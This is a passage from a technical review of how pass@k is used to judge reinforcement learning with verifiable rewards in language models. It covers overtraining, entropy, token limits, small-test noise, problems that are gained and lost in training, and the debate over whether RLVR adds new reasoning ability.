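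The overtraining study has better evidence on timing. Between epochs 5 and 20, the last three-quarters of the schedule, average pass@1 on two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@1 on the validation problems also levelled off in this run, as described earlier, and the results on the harder tests show that the model had almost stopped learning anything that carried over to new problems.

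To find out which updates lower pass@k, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems where the base model got a certain number of eight rollouts right (zero, one, four or eight). Training on the problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on problems with at least one correct rollout could lower it, and the declines tended to grow with the number of correct rollouts.

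The model could learn from all-wrong groups because the study used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting GRPO's group average. An all-wrong group therefore lowered the probability of all eight sampled answers and left more for others. Under plain GRPO, the same groups would have had no effect. Training only on all-wrong groups also means every update pushes probabilities down, while training only on all-correct groups means every update pushes them up, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the success level from the effect of the direction of the updates. The all-wrong groups also include some problems the model can solve, since a problem with a success probability of p = 0.05 yields no correct answers in eight samples about two times out of three.

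The paper turns the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. After each group of eight rollouts, the method estimates how much a higher success rate on that problem would add to pass@16, and weights the update accordingly. Problems with no successes get about 67% of the weight, those with one get 23%, and those with two or three get the rest. Problems with four or more successes get no update. The table compares gating with simpler ways of limiting overtraining. The baseline already gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

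| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| Baseline, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Baseline, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| Baseline, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| Gating, 20 epochs | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

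Stopping training after a quarter of the schedule kept about four-fifths of the gain in pass@1 on each test and recovered part of the lost pass@256. Gating recovered all of the loss, but on these three tests it did little more than return pass@256 to the base model's level. Its 0.2-point gain over the base model on MinervaMath is less than one problem out of 272. Gating also gave a lower pass@1 than ordinary GRPO, 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench. Every figure comes from a single training run of one 7-billion-parameter model, so differences of about a point may be noise.

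The study also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that the model lost more problems than it gained.

Training only on hard problems can make a model forget how to solve easy ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small controlled experiment, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from data where some digits were much more common than others. The network was then trained further with GRPO. Practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k fell again as the network forgot the common ones. When GRPO started from a network with random weights, pass@k did not shrink. The paper reports a similar trade-off in language models, where training on hard problems did most to widen the range of problems the model could solve, but too much of it led to forgetting on easy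 ones.

### How much does falling entropy explain?

A common explanation for a falling pass@k is loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. As entropy falls, rollouts become more alike, so extra attempts add less. Entropy and pass@k often change at about the same time. In the cross-domain study, pass@k at the largest k fell early in training, then began to rise slowly at about step 160, the end of the first epoch. Entropy dropped rapidly until the same point and then levelled off. This is only one run, and the shared timing doesn't prove that entropy loss caused the fall, but the run does show that an early fall in pass@k can partly reverse as training continues.

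Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explains the whole loss in pass@k by raising a trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs had about the same entropy as the base model's. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

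Zhou's model may explain this. A higher temperature makes every choice of token more random, but it can't selectively restore a line of reasoning that training has made extremely improbable. Two models can have the same entropy but spread their probability over quite different answers, only some of which are correct.

Attempts to keep the whole model close to its starting point have also had mixed results. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the base model, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. In the theorem-proving experiments, He and colleagues made an existing penalty five times stronger. This stopped pass@k from deteriorating at large k but brought little improvement over the original model, because training still did not make the rarest correct proofs more likely.

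## When does pass@k stop telling training methods apart?

Researchers who propose a change to RLVR usually train one model with it and one without, then compare their pass@k. If the scores tie, the change may have had no effect, or the test may have failed to detect the effect. A small test can also show a difference between two equally good methods by chance.

### Six algorithms on an easy test and a harder one

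Yue and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, all on the 2,000 Omni-MATH problems described earlier. The table gives the results, in percent, on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Algorithm | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
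| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

On MATH500, the base model left only 19 of the 500 problems unsolved at k = 256, and the best and worst training algorithms were five problems apart, so pass@256 is useless for ranking them.

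A ceiling can't explain the similar scores on Omni-MATH, because the base model left about 250 problems unsolved. An algorithm that made many of them solvable would have scored clearly higher, but the trained models' scores at k = 256 span only 2.7 points, or 22 problems, and the base model's score falls within that range. This is fairly good evidence that none of the six algorithms adds much to what the base model can solve in 256 attempts. Their similarity is not surprising, since they all start from the same model and problems and learn from the model's own rollouts.

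Yue and colleagues compare the algorithms by a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They report gaps from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO and call the variation minor, though the scores in the table imply a wider range, from 41.0 to 45.3. The base model's pass@256 of 69.1 is the same in every comparison, so the gap adds no information to pass@1. Subtracting pass@1 from such a large constant also makes the differences look small. Relative to the base model, RLOO raised pass@1 by 17.9 points and ReMax by 13.6, so RLOO's gain was nearly a third larger.

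The algorithms' order at k = 256 is less certain. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 borderline problems within 256 attempts. Sampling luck would then give its score a standard deviation of five problems, or 0.6 points, and a second training run could move the score further. With one reported run per algorithm, we can't say whether DAPO would come last again if the training were repeated.

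### Answers that a model can guess

Guessing can also push pass@k to its ceiling. The untrained model reached 100% on the OMEGA questions described earlier, which have only 30 possible answers, so no training method could have beaten it there. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. Yue and colleagues removed such questions from two tests of visual reasoning before computing pass@k.

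Larger answer spaces delay the problem but don't remove it. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these papers use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly among them would have a pass@k of 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024, the largest k Yue and colleagues used on AIME 2024. Language models don't guess uniformly, so these figures only indicate the scale of the risk.

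To check how much guessing mattered, they had the base model answer the AIME 2024 problems repeatedly without written reasoning. They treated a problem as guessable, and removed it, if the model was right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time. This removed 12 of the 30 problems. On the remaining 18, the base model still caught up with the trained one at large k, so guessing on the removed problems does not explain that pattern. The filter is crude, though, because occasional success without written reasoning may also reflect some real ability. Programming tests largely avoid the guessing problem, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

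Requiring a minimum success rate can also reveal differences that guessing hides. On a harder version of the OMEGA questions, the base model beat the trained models at large k, but its share of solved problems fell sharply once Dragoi and colleagues required a success rate of at least 2.5%.

### Answers that run out of tokens

Evaluators limit the length of each rollout and mark it wrong if it reaches the limit before giving a final answer. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, an audit mainly concerned with judge models. They gave two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, the 30 English problems of AIME 2026 and drew 64 rollouts per problem. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, 84–90% of the rollouts reached the limit before giving a final answer, and both models had a pass@64 of 40.0%. With a limit of 65,536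 tokens, only 9–18% did, and the same models both had a pass@64 of 96.7%.

The two models tied on pass@64 at both limits, although the larger one was clearly better at pass@1, scoring 16.2% against 10.5% with the short limit and 84.5% against 75.4% with the long one. At the short limit, both were probably held back by how many problems they could finish in the space allowed. At the long limit, each solved 29 of the 30 problems, so the test was too easy for pass@64 to separate them.

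The token limit can even reverse a comparison. Taşaltı and colleagues also ran both models with thinking mode switched off, again with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On the English problems, average pass@64 was 91.7% without thinking and 40.0% with it. On a Turkish translation of the same problems, where far fewer of the thinking rollouts ran out of tokens, it was 88.3% without thinking and 85.0% with it. A reader who saw only the English results might conclude that thinking had made the models much worse at mathematics.

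The same distortion affects comparisons between training methods that change the length of the model's answers. At a tight limit, a method that lengthens answers will lower the score and one that shortens them will raise it, even if neither changes which problems the model can solve with enough room. Pass@k can also flatten during a training run because answers have grown longer and more of them hit the limit.

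### Thirty problems and one lucky rollout

On a 30-problem test such as AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If we treat the problems as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points.

That figure overstates the uncertainty when two models take the same test, because both face the same easy and hard problems. A fairer comparison counts only the problems that one model solved and the other did not. If one model solved five that the other missed, and missed two that the other solved, it leads by 10 points on a 30-problem test. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. The smallest lead that brings this probability below 5% is six problems, or 20 points, and only if the leading model missed none that the other solved.

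Few published comparisons on AIME reach it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary RLVR with a curriculum that repeats three steps. It finds problems at the edge of the model's ability, trains the model on a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model, and then applies reinforcement learning to a selection of problems weighted towards harder ones. These are their scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, in percent:

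| k | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 64 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| 128 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| 256 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

At k = 256, all three models solve 16 problems, though not necessarily the same ones. At k = 128, the curriculum model leads the base model by five problems, still short of six. The paper's summary of results instead gives the curriculum model 63.3% at k = 256, so the paper is consistent only about the tie between the base model and ordinary RLVR. These two also tie at k = 256 when the base model is plain Qwen2.5-7B, with 26.7% each, although at k = 64 the base model scores 10.0% and ordinary RLVR scores 23.3%.

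Every score in the table is a whole number of problems, even at k = 1. The standard estimator would have used all 256 rollouts at each k and produced fractions, so the paper seems to have recorded only whether any of the first k rollouts was correct. This makes the curves much noisier than they need to be, which may explain why the base model appears to gain five problems between k = 128 and k = 256.

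When k equals the number of rollouts, the standard estimator only records whether any rollout solved the problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.0027 per rollout, it has an even chance of solving it at least once in 256 rollouts, so two evaluations of the same model would disagree about that problem half the time. The estimate for that problem has a standard deviation of 0.50, which falls to about 0.22 if pass@256 is computed from 1,024 rollouts. Yue and colleagues drew only as many rollouts as the largest k they plotted, so the right-hand end of each curve, which their argument depends on, is the noisiest part.

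The same noise affects lists of "solvable" and "unsolvable" problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies whether these lists stay the same when researchers resample the rollouts, and argues that the number of rollouts should count as part of the measurement. This also matters for training, because some methods use such lists to choose training problems.

### How much do seeds and settings matter?

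Sampling noise is large even at k = 1. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each. The seed fixes the random choices during sampling. They report that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 and the 40-problem AMC 2023. In their final results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024 and usually below 2 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

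Other settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, moved them by up to 8. Running the same evaluation on a different computing cluster changed one small model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests, a generous token limit, and a temperature tuned for each model.

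They then retested published models under these conditions. Several came from further reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning examples. That starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Of the retrained models, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests, and it scored 37.0% on AIME 2024.

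The retest mainly casts doubt on small gains measured on small tests. Reinforcement learning still produced large, clear gains when training started from a base model that had not already learned from reasoning examples. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500.

It also includes a case where a difference appears in pass@1 but not in pass@k. The table gives the change in AIME 2024 score relative to the shared starting model, in percentage points.

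| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

At k = 10, the model with no established gain scores slightly higher than the one with a clear gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues argue against a general loss of diversity in reinforcement learning because pass@k mostly rose at k = 5 and k = 10. But the falls described earlier appear mainly at k = 128 or 256, so a test that stops at k = 10 provides little evidence about them.

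Later papers have repeated their evaluations more often, with mixed results. *TGRL* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO over five evaluation seeds, averaging 16 rollouts per problem in each. The new method led by 3.0 to 6.9 points on AIME, and the standard deviations were typically 1 to 4 points, so averaging can separate methods on a small test if the gap is large enough. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) evaluated one trained model six times, got AIME 2025 scores from 20.4% to 23.3%, and treats small differences between runs with caution. *CircuitLens* (2026) leaves AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 out of its main analysis because results on them vary too much.

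New evaluation seeds only change the sampled answers, so researchers also have to repeat the training to find out whether a method works reliably. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) runs the training three times for each method. For a 3-billion-parameter model, its method raised the score on GSM8K, which has over a thousand test problems, from 84.6% to 86.2%, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The score on AIME 2025 rose more, from 4.4% to 6.7%, but the standard deviations were 1.9 and 3.3, so that gain is much less well established.

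Three runs are still too few for most claims. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma uses a standard calculation for the number of training runs each method needs:

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation between training runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The two z values correspond to the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a missed effect, and at the usual 5% and 20% they add up to 2.8. With the variation Verma measured, a σ of about 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so confirming many published improvements would take more runs than their authors could afford.

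### Success rates with intervals

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose to drop pass@k and report estimated success rates with a measure of uncertainty. Their method is Bayesian. Before any rollouts, it treats every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers in N rollouts, the estimate for that problem is

m = (c + 1) / (N + 2), with variance m(1 − m) / (N + 3)

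If two of 16 answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.086. If none are correct, the estimate is 0.056 rather than zero, because the model might still be able to solve the problem. The test score is the average of these estimates across problems, and its variance is the sum of their variances divided by the square of the number of problems.

To compare two models with scores μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the method computes

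z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A z of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the higher-scoring model really has the higher success rate on these problems. Below 1.645, the models count as tied. A version that sorts answers into more than two categories can give partial credit or penalise badly formatted answers.

Hariri and colleagues tested how many rollouts it takes for a ranking of models to settle. They drew 80 rollouts per problem from each of 11 models, using problems from four mathematics competitions, and ranked the models on all 80. Then they looked for the number of rollouts after which a ranking matched this final one and stopped changing. On HMMT 2025, their method needed 44.2 rollouts on average and the best version of pass@k (with k = 2, 4 or 8) needed 69.5. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle within 80 rollouts.

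The comparison favours their method, though, because the final ranking is based on average accuracy, which is pass@1. Pass@8 measures something different and may rightly rank two models in the opposite order, yet the test counts that as a failure to settle. The faster settling comes from using pass@1 instead of pass@k. The Bayesian calculation adds the intervals, but it doesn't make the ranking settle faster than a plain average would, since Hariri and colleagues prove that, starting from equal likelihoods, their scores always rank the models in the same order as average accuracy.

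Those intervals show when the data don't support a ranking. In a simulation with 30 questions, two artificial models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 rollouts per question, the method ordered them correctly 83.7% of the time. It needed about 200 rollouts for 95% confidence. The intervals account only for randomness in sampling answers to a fixed set of problems, so a clear difference on one set of 30 may disappear on another set or after retraining.

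The approach is also hard to extend to large k, where the same starting assumption is too optimistic, as it was in the overtraining study. Even after all 256 rollouts fail, that assumption implies an expected pass@256 of 0.50.

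## Can a flat curve hide gains and losses that cancel out?

Pass@k is an average, so a newly solved problem can offset a newly lost one and leave the score unchanged, as nearly happened at k = 256 in the worked test of 100 problems. Gains and losses cancelled exactly in a real run reported in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which used DAPO, one of the six algorithms compared earlier, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 272 problems of MinervaMath, pass@256 was 62.5% both before training and after 150 steps, but the model did not solve the same set of problems each time. The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 rollouts was correct.

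| | Solved after | Not solved after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 161 | 9 | 170 |
| Not solved before | 9 | 93 | 102 |
| Total | 170 | 102 | 272 |

The two scores give only the totals. If the model solved 170 problems each time, it gained as many as it lost, but that number could be anything from 0 to 102. To find it, an evaluator has to keep the result for every problem and compare the two checkpoints problem by problem. The change in the score is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by 272. When k is smaller than the number of rollouts, each problem contributes a fraction, and the evaluator can add up the rises and falls in those fractions separately.

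Wu and colleagues call the set of problems a model solves at least once its "empirical support", and they name the four cells preservation (161 here), shrinkage (9 lost), expansion (9 gained) and out of support (93). They also compute a retention rate, the share of previously solved problems that the model still solves (161/170, or 0.95), and a discovery rate, the share of currently solved problems that are new (9/170, or 0.05). A third measure, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is harder to interpret. A model that solves all 40 problems of AMC 2023 before and after training scores zero, because it had no new problems left to solve.

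### How many problems change places?

Chen and colleagues studied overtraining by following 976 problems from AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench through a 20-epoch run. The base model missed 265 of them in 256 rollouts. The trained model solved 70 of those 265 after two epochs, but only 38 after twenty. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, as rare solutions disappeared during training. In the DAPO run on OlympiadBench, gains also shrank and losses grew, from 13 problems gained and 22 lost at step 30 to 5 gained and 61 lost at step 300.

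Gains and losses can be much closer to equal. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. On average across five mathematics tests, the trained model gained 5.4% of the problems and lost 6.3%. Nearly 12% of the problems therefore switched between solved and unsolved, while pass@256 fell by only 0.9 points, from 64.0% to 63.1%. It is doubtful that GRPO really lost more than it gained, because three of the five tests have only 30 problems, and one problem on any of them moves the average by 0.67 points. Over three training runs, GRPO's pass@256 averaged 64.8%, slightly above the base model's score.

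The table can also show how a new method improves the score. Flat-RLVR steers training towards weights where small changes do little harm to the training objective. With this addition, GRPO gained 6.3% of problems and lost 2.8%. It beat plain GRPO by 4.4 points, with 3.5 points coming from losing fewer problems and 0.9 from gaining more.

Raw counts of gains and losses depend partly on how many problems could be gained or lost, so the next table adds two rates. The first row is the overtraining run. The other rows come from Wu and colleagues, who compared published models with the models they were trained from.

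| Trained model | Both | Lost | Gained | Neither | Lost, % of those solved before | Gained, % of those missed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, epoch 20 | 559 | 152 | 38 | 227 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. ProRL lost 3.6 problems for each one it gained, but its starting model solved three times as many problems as it missed, so the share of solved problems lost is close to the share of missed problems gained. AceReason-Nemotron lost twice as many problems as it gained, yet it gained a larger share of the missed problems than it lost of the solved ones. The counts determine how pass@k changes, while the shares are better for judging whether training favours losses. Even the shares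 are not quite a fair comparison, because some missed problems are far beyond the model.

Models lose problems under other kinds of training too. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. On MinervaMath, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the one trained with DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

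### Which problems move?

Yue and colleagues plotted histograms of per-problem success rates before and after RLVR. After training, fewer problems had low success rates such as 0.1 or 0.2 and more had rates near 1, but the number at zero also grew. The histograms give more detail than the score, but they still don't show where each problem started, so the new problems at zero could have come from 0.2 or from 0.004.

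Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tracked how training changed results on individual problems. They drew 256 rollouts for each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from a version of it trained with a GRPO variant, and grouped the problems by how many rollouts the base model got right. Of the 78 problems with 65 to 128 correct rollouts before training, 65 moved to the highest group and one dropped. Among problems with one to four correct rollouts, 61.1% stayed in the same group, 22.2% moved up and 16.7% fell to zero correct rollouts. Pass@256 hardly changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, pass@256 was 95.8% before and after training, while pass@1 rose from 54.9% to 63.6%.

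They conclude that RLVR trades worse results on the hardest problems for better results on the easier ones. There is good evidence for the gains on easier problems, but not for the losses on the hardest. Among problems with one to four correct rollouts, more improved than declined, and chance alone could explain most of the declines.

### How much of the movement is sampling noise?

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.005 per attempt, it has a 28% chance of getting no correct answer in 256 rollouts. If an evaluator tests the same model twice, the problem has a 20% chance of looking like a gain (missed, then solved) and the same chance of looking like a loss. These two chances are equal for any p that doesn't change between tests. Noise therefore adds equally to the gain and loss counts on average, so their difference is more reliable than their sum.

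An evaluator can measure this noise most directly by drawing a second set of 256 rollouts from the same checkpoint and filling in the two-by-two table with the two sets. Every apparent gain or loss is then due to chance, and a training run's gains and losses mean little unless they exceed these counts. An evaluator who has only 256 rollouts can split them in half to get a baseline for k = 128.

We can roughly estimate this baseline for the problems with one to four correct rollouts. If a problem's true success rate is 1/256, a new set of 256 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no correct answer. For rates of 2/256, 3/256 and 4/256, the chances are 13%, 5% and 2%. If the four counts are equally common, about 14% of these problems would fall to zero without any training, compared with the 16.7% that fell to zero after training.

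Chen and colleagues use a statistical test instead of resampling. Suppose a problem has no correct rollouts before training and c correct rollouts after it. If its success rate has not changed, the c successes are equally likely to be anywhere among the 512 rollouts, and the chance that all of them come from the later checkpoint is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

which is close to 1/2^c. With one success the chance is 50%, so a gain that rests on a single correct rollout is very weak evidence. With five successes it is 3%, and with seven it is below 1%. The same formula applies to losses, with c counting the base model's correct rollouts. The table divides the gains and losses at epoch 20 in this way.

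| Correct rollouts at the checkpoint that solved the problem | Chance if p is unchanged | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21 | 61 |
| 2 to 4 | 25% to 6% | 14 | 59 |
| 5 or more | 3% or less | 3 | 32 |
| Total | | 38 | 152 |

Noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses in each row. But losses are about three times as common as gains in the first row and more than ten times as common in the last, so the model did lose many problems it could once solve. The evidence for gains is much weaker. The test applies to one problem at a time, and with hundreds of problems a few will pass it by luck, so even the three strongest gains are uncertain.

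The early peak in gains is also less impressive than it looks, because 43 of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2 had only one correct rollout. Only three had five or more, the same number as at epoch 20. Chen and colleagues report that 134 of the 265 missed problems were solved at at least one of six checkpoints. But a problem with a constant success rate of 0.0005 would have a 54% chance of being solved at least once in six such evaluations. The 68 problems solved at two consecutive checkpoints are somewhat better evidence, though a problem with a consistently low but nonzero success rate can also be solved twice in a row.

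The test can't correct for differences in scoring. In the main results of the overtraining study, the base model has a pass@256 of 78.5% on OlympiadBench, but the counts used for tracking imply 71.4%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of about 48 problems. A different rule for extracting answers might, since Chen and colleagues found that accepting any boxed answer in a response raised the base model's scores. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with logic puzzles, where the base model often gave answers in a form the checker didn't recognise. They clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats. Without such changes, a model that had only learned the expected format would seem to have learned to solve new problems.

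### Do two training methods solve the same problems?

The same table can be used to compare two methods whose scores are close. In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) modified GRPO to encourage more varied solutions. When all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, they prompt the model for a different solution and train on it if a judge model rates it sound and distinct. They compared this method with plain GRPO on two tests of 400 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On Omni-MATH, they used a version that switches to the new method partway through training.

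| Test | Both | Only GRPO | Only ROAM-GRPO | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 352 | 12 | 7 | 29 |
| Omni-MATH | 146 | 19 | 38 | 197 |

Of the problems that at least one method solved, both solved 95% on MATH but only 72% on Omni-MATH. Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because two models that each solve about 90% of a test must both solve at least 80% of it. Noise probably explains another part, because at k = 16 sampling luck matters most for problems with success rates near 0.04, and a hard test is likely to contain more of them. We can't tell how many of the 57 disagreements on Omni-MATH come from the training method without evaluating the same checkpoint more than once.

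ROAM-GRPO's lead there, 38 problems to 19, would occur between two equally good models only about 2% of the time. However, Duan and Thomson picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same test, which makes a lead by chance more likely. The 203 problems solved by at least one method also don't show that combining the methods beats using either alone, because that total took 32 rollouts per problem and the fair comparison is with a single model's pass@32.

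## Does a flat or falling curve mean that training adds no new ability?

Yue and colleagues made the best-known argument that RLVR adds no new ability. They compared the pass@k curves of base models and their trained versions, and found that the trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k. They concluded that training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without giving it new ones.

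### Sampling curves that cross

For mathematics, they mostly tested published models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six tests ranged from grade-school questions to AIME 2024. Base and trained models got the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

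The trained models started higher, but the base models' scores rose faster with k and overtook theirs once k reached the tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Even a trained model that began nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. The curves were similar for programming and visual reasoning. The programming results matter most here because guesses rarely pass unit tests.

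Even in their own data, the base model does not always overtake the trained models as k grows. In their comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, and three did on Omni-MATH. These leads are six problems at most, so they are better read as ties.

Three further checks support the argument. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with one ambiguous case excluded, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

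The last check uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

and a lower value means a less surprising answer. Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from both models. The base model found the trained model's answers about as unsurprising as the most typical of its own.

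### From crossing curves to "no new reasoning"

The inference needs five premises:

1. Pass@k at large k shows which problems a model can solve.
2. At large k, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model, including nearly all of those that the trained model solves.
3. The base model solves them through sound reasoning and not by luck.
4. The base model was already likely to produce the trained model's answers.
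5. These models, tests and training runs are typical of current RLVR.

It follows that current RLVR makes existing reasoning more frequent and adds none.

The perplexity check is weak evidence for the fourth premise, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%, yet the base model would need a million attempts, on average, to take it once. The check also used two randomly chosen problems, so it reveals little about the problems that matter most, those that only the trained model solves.

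The hand checks are better evidence that the reasoning is sound, but the AIME sample is tiny, and critics argue that base models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. Most other replies are about what large-k scores can show and whether the experiments were typical.

### Possible, findable or reliable?

"Ability" can mean three things in this debate. A correct answer is possible if the model assigns it any probability above zero, findable if it turns up within a practical number of attempts, and reliable if the model produces it most of the time.

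A language model gives every token some probability, so every answer that fits within the length limit is possible both before and after training, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. If "new ability" meant producing an answer that used to have zero probability, no training method could add any. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so their argument is about which answers a model can find within realistic budgets of 128 or 1,024 samples.

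Suppose training raises a problem's success rate p from 0.000001 to 0.01. Its pass@256 rises from 0.0003 to 0.92, so 256 samples will now probably include a correct answer. A correct answer was possible before training, and a single sample is still unlikely to produce one. If training instead raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, a single sample becomes reliable, but 256 samples would almost certainly have included a correct answer even before training. RLVR clearly produces the second kind of change, but researchers dispute how often it produces the first.

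### Is the metric biased against gains?

Pass@k at large k misses most gains in reliability, as the formula shows, but pass@256 rises a great deal on a problem when the model becomes able to find a correct answer within 256 samples. Critics of the argument are therefore only partly right that pass@k at large k misses most of what RLVR improves.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model's pass@k curve was clearly above the base model's throughout, so pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. The contrast with reinforcement learning also suggests that the limit comes from training a model only on its own answers.

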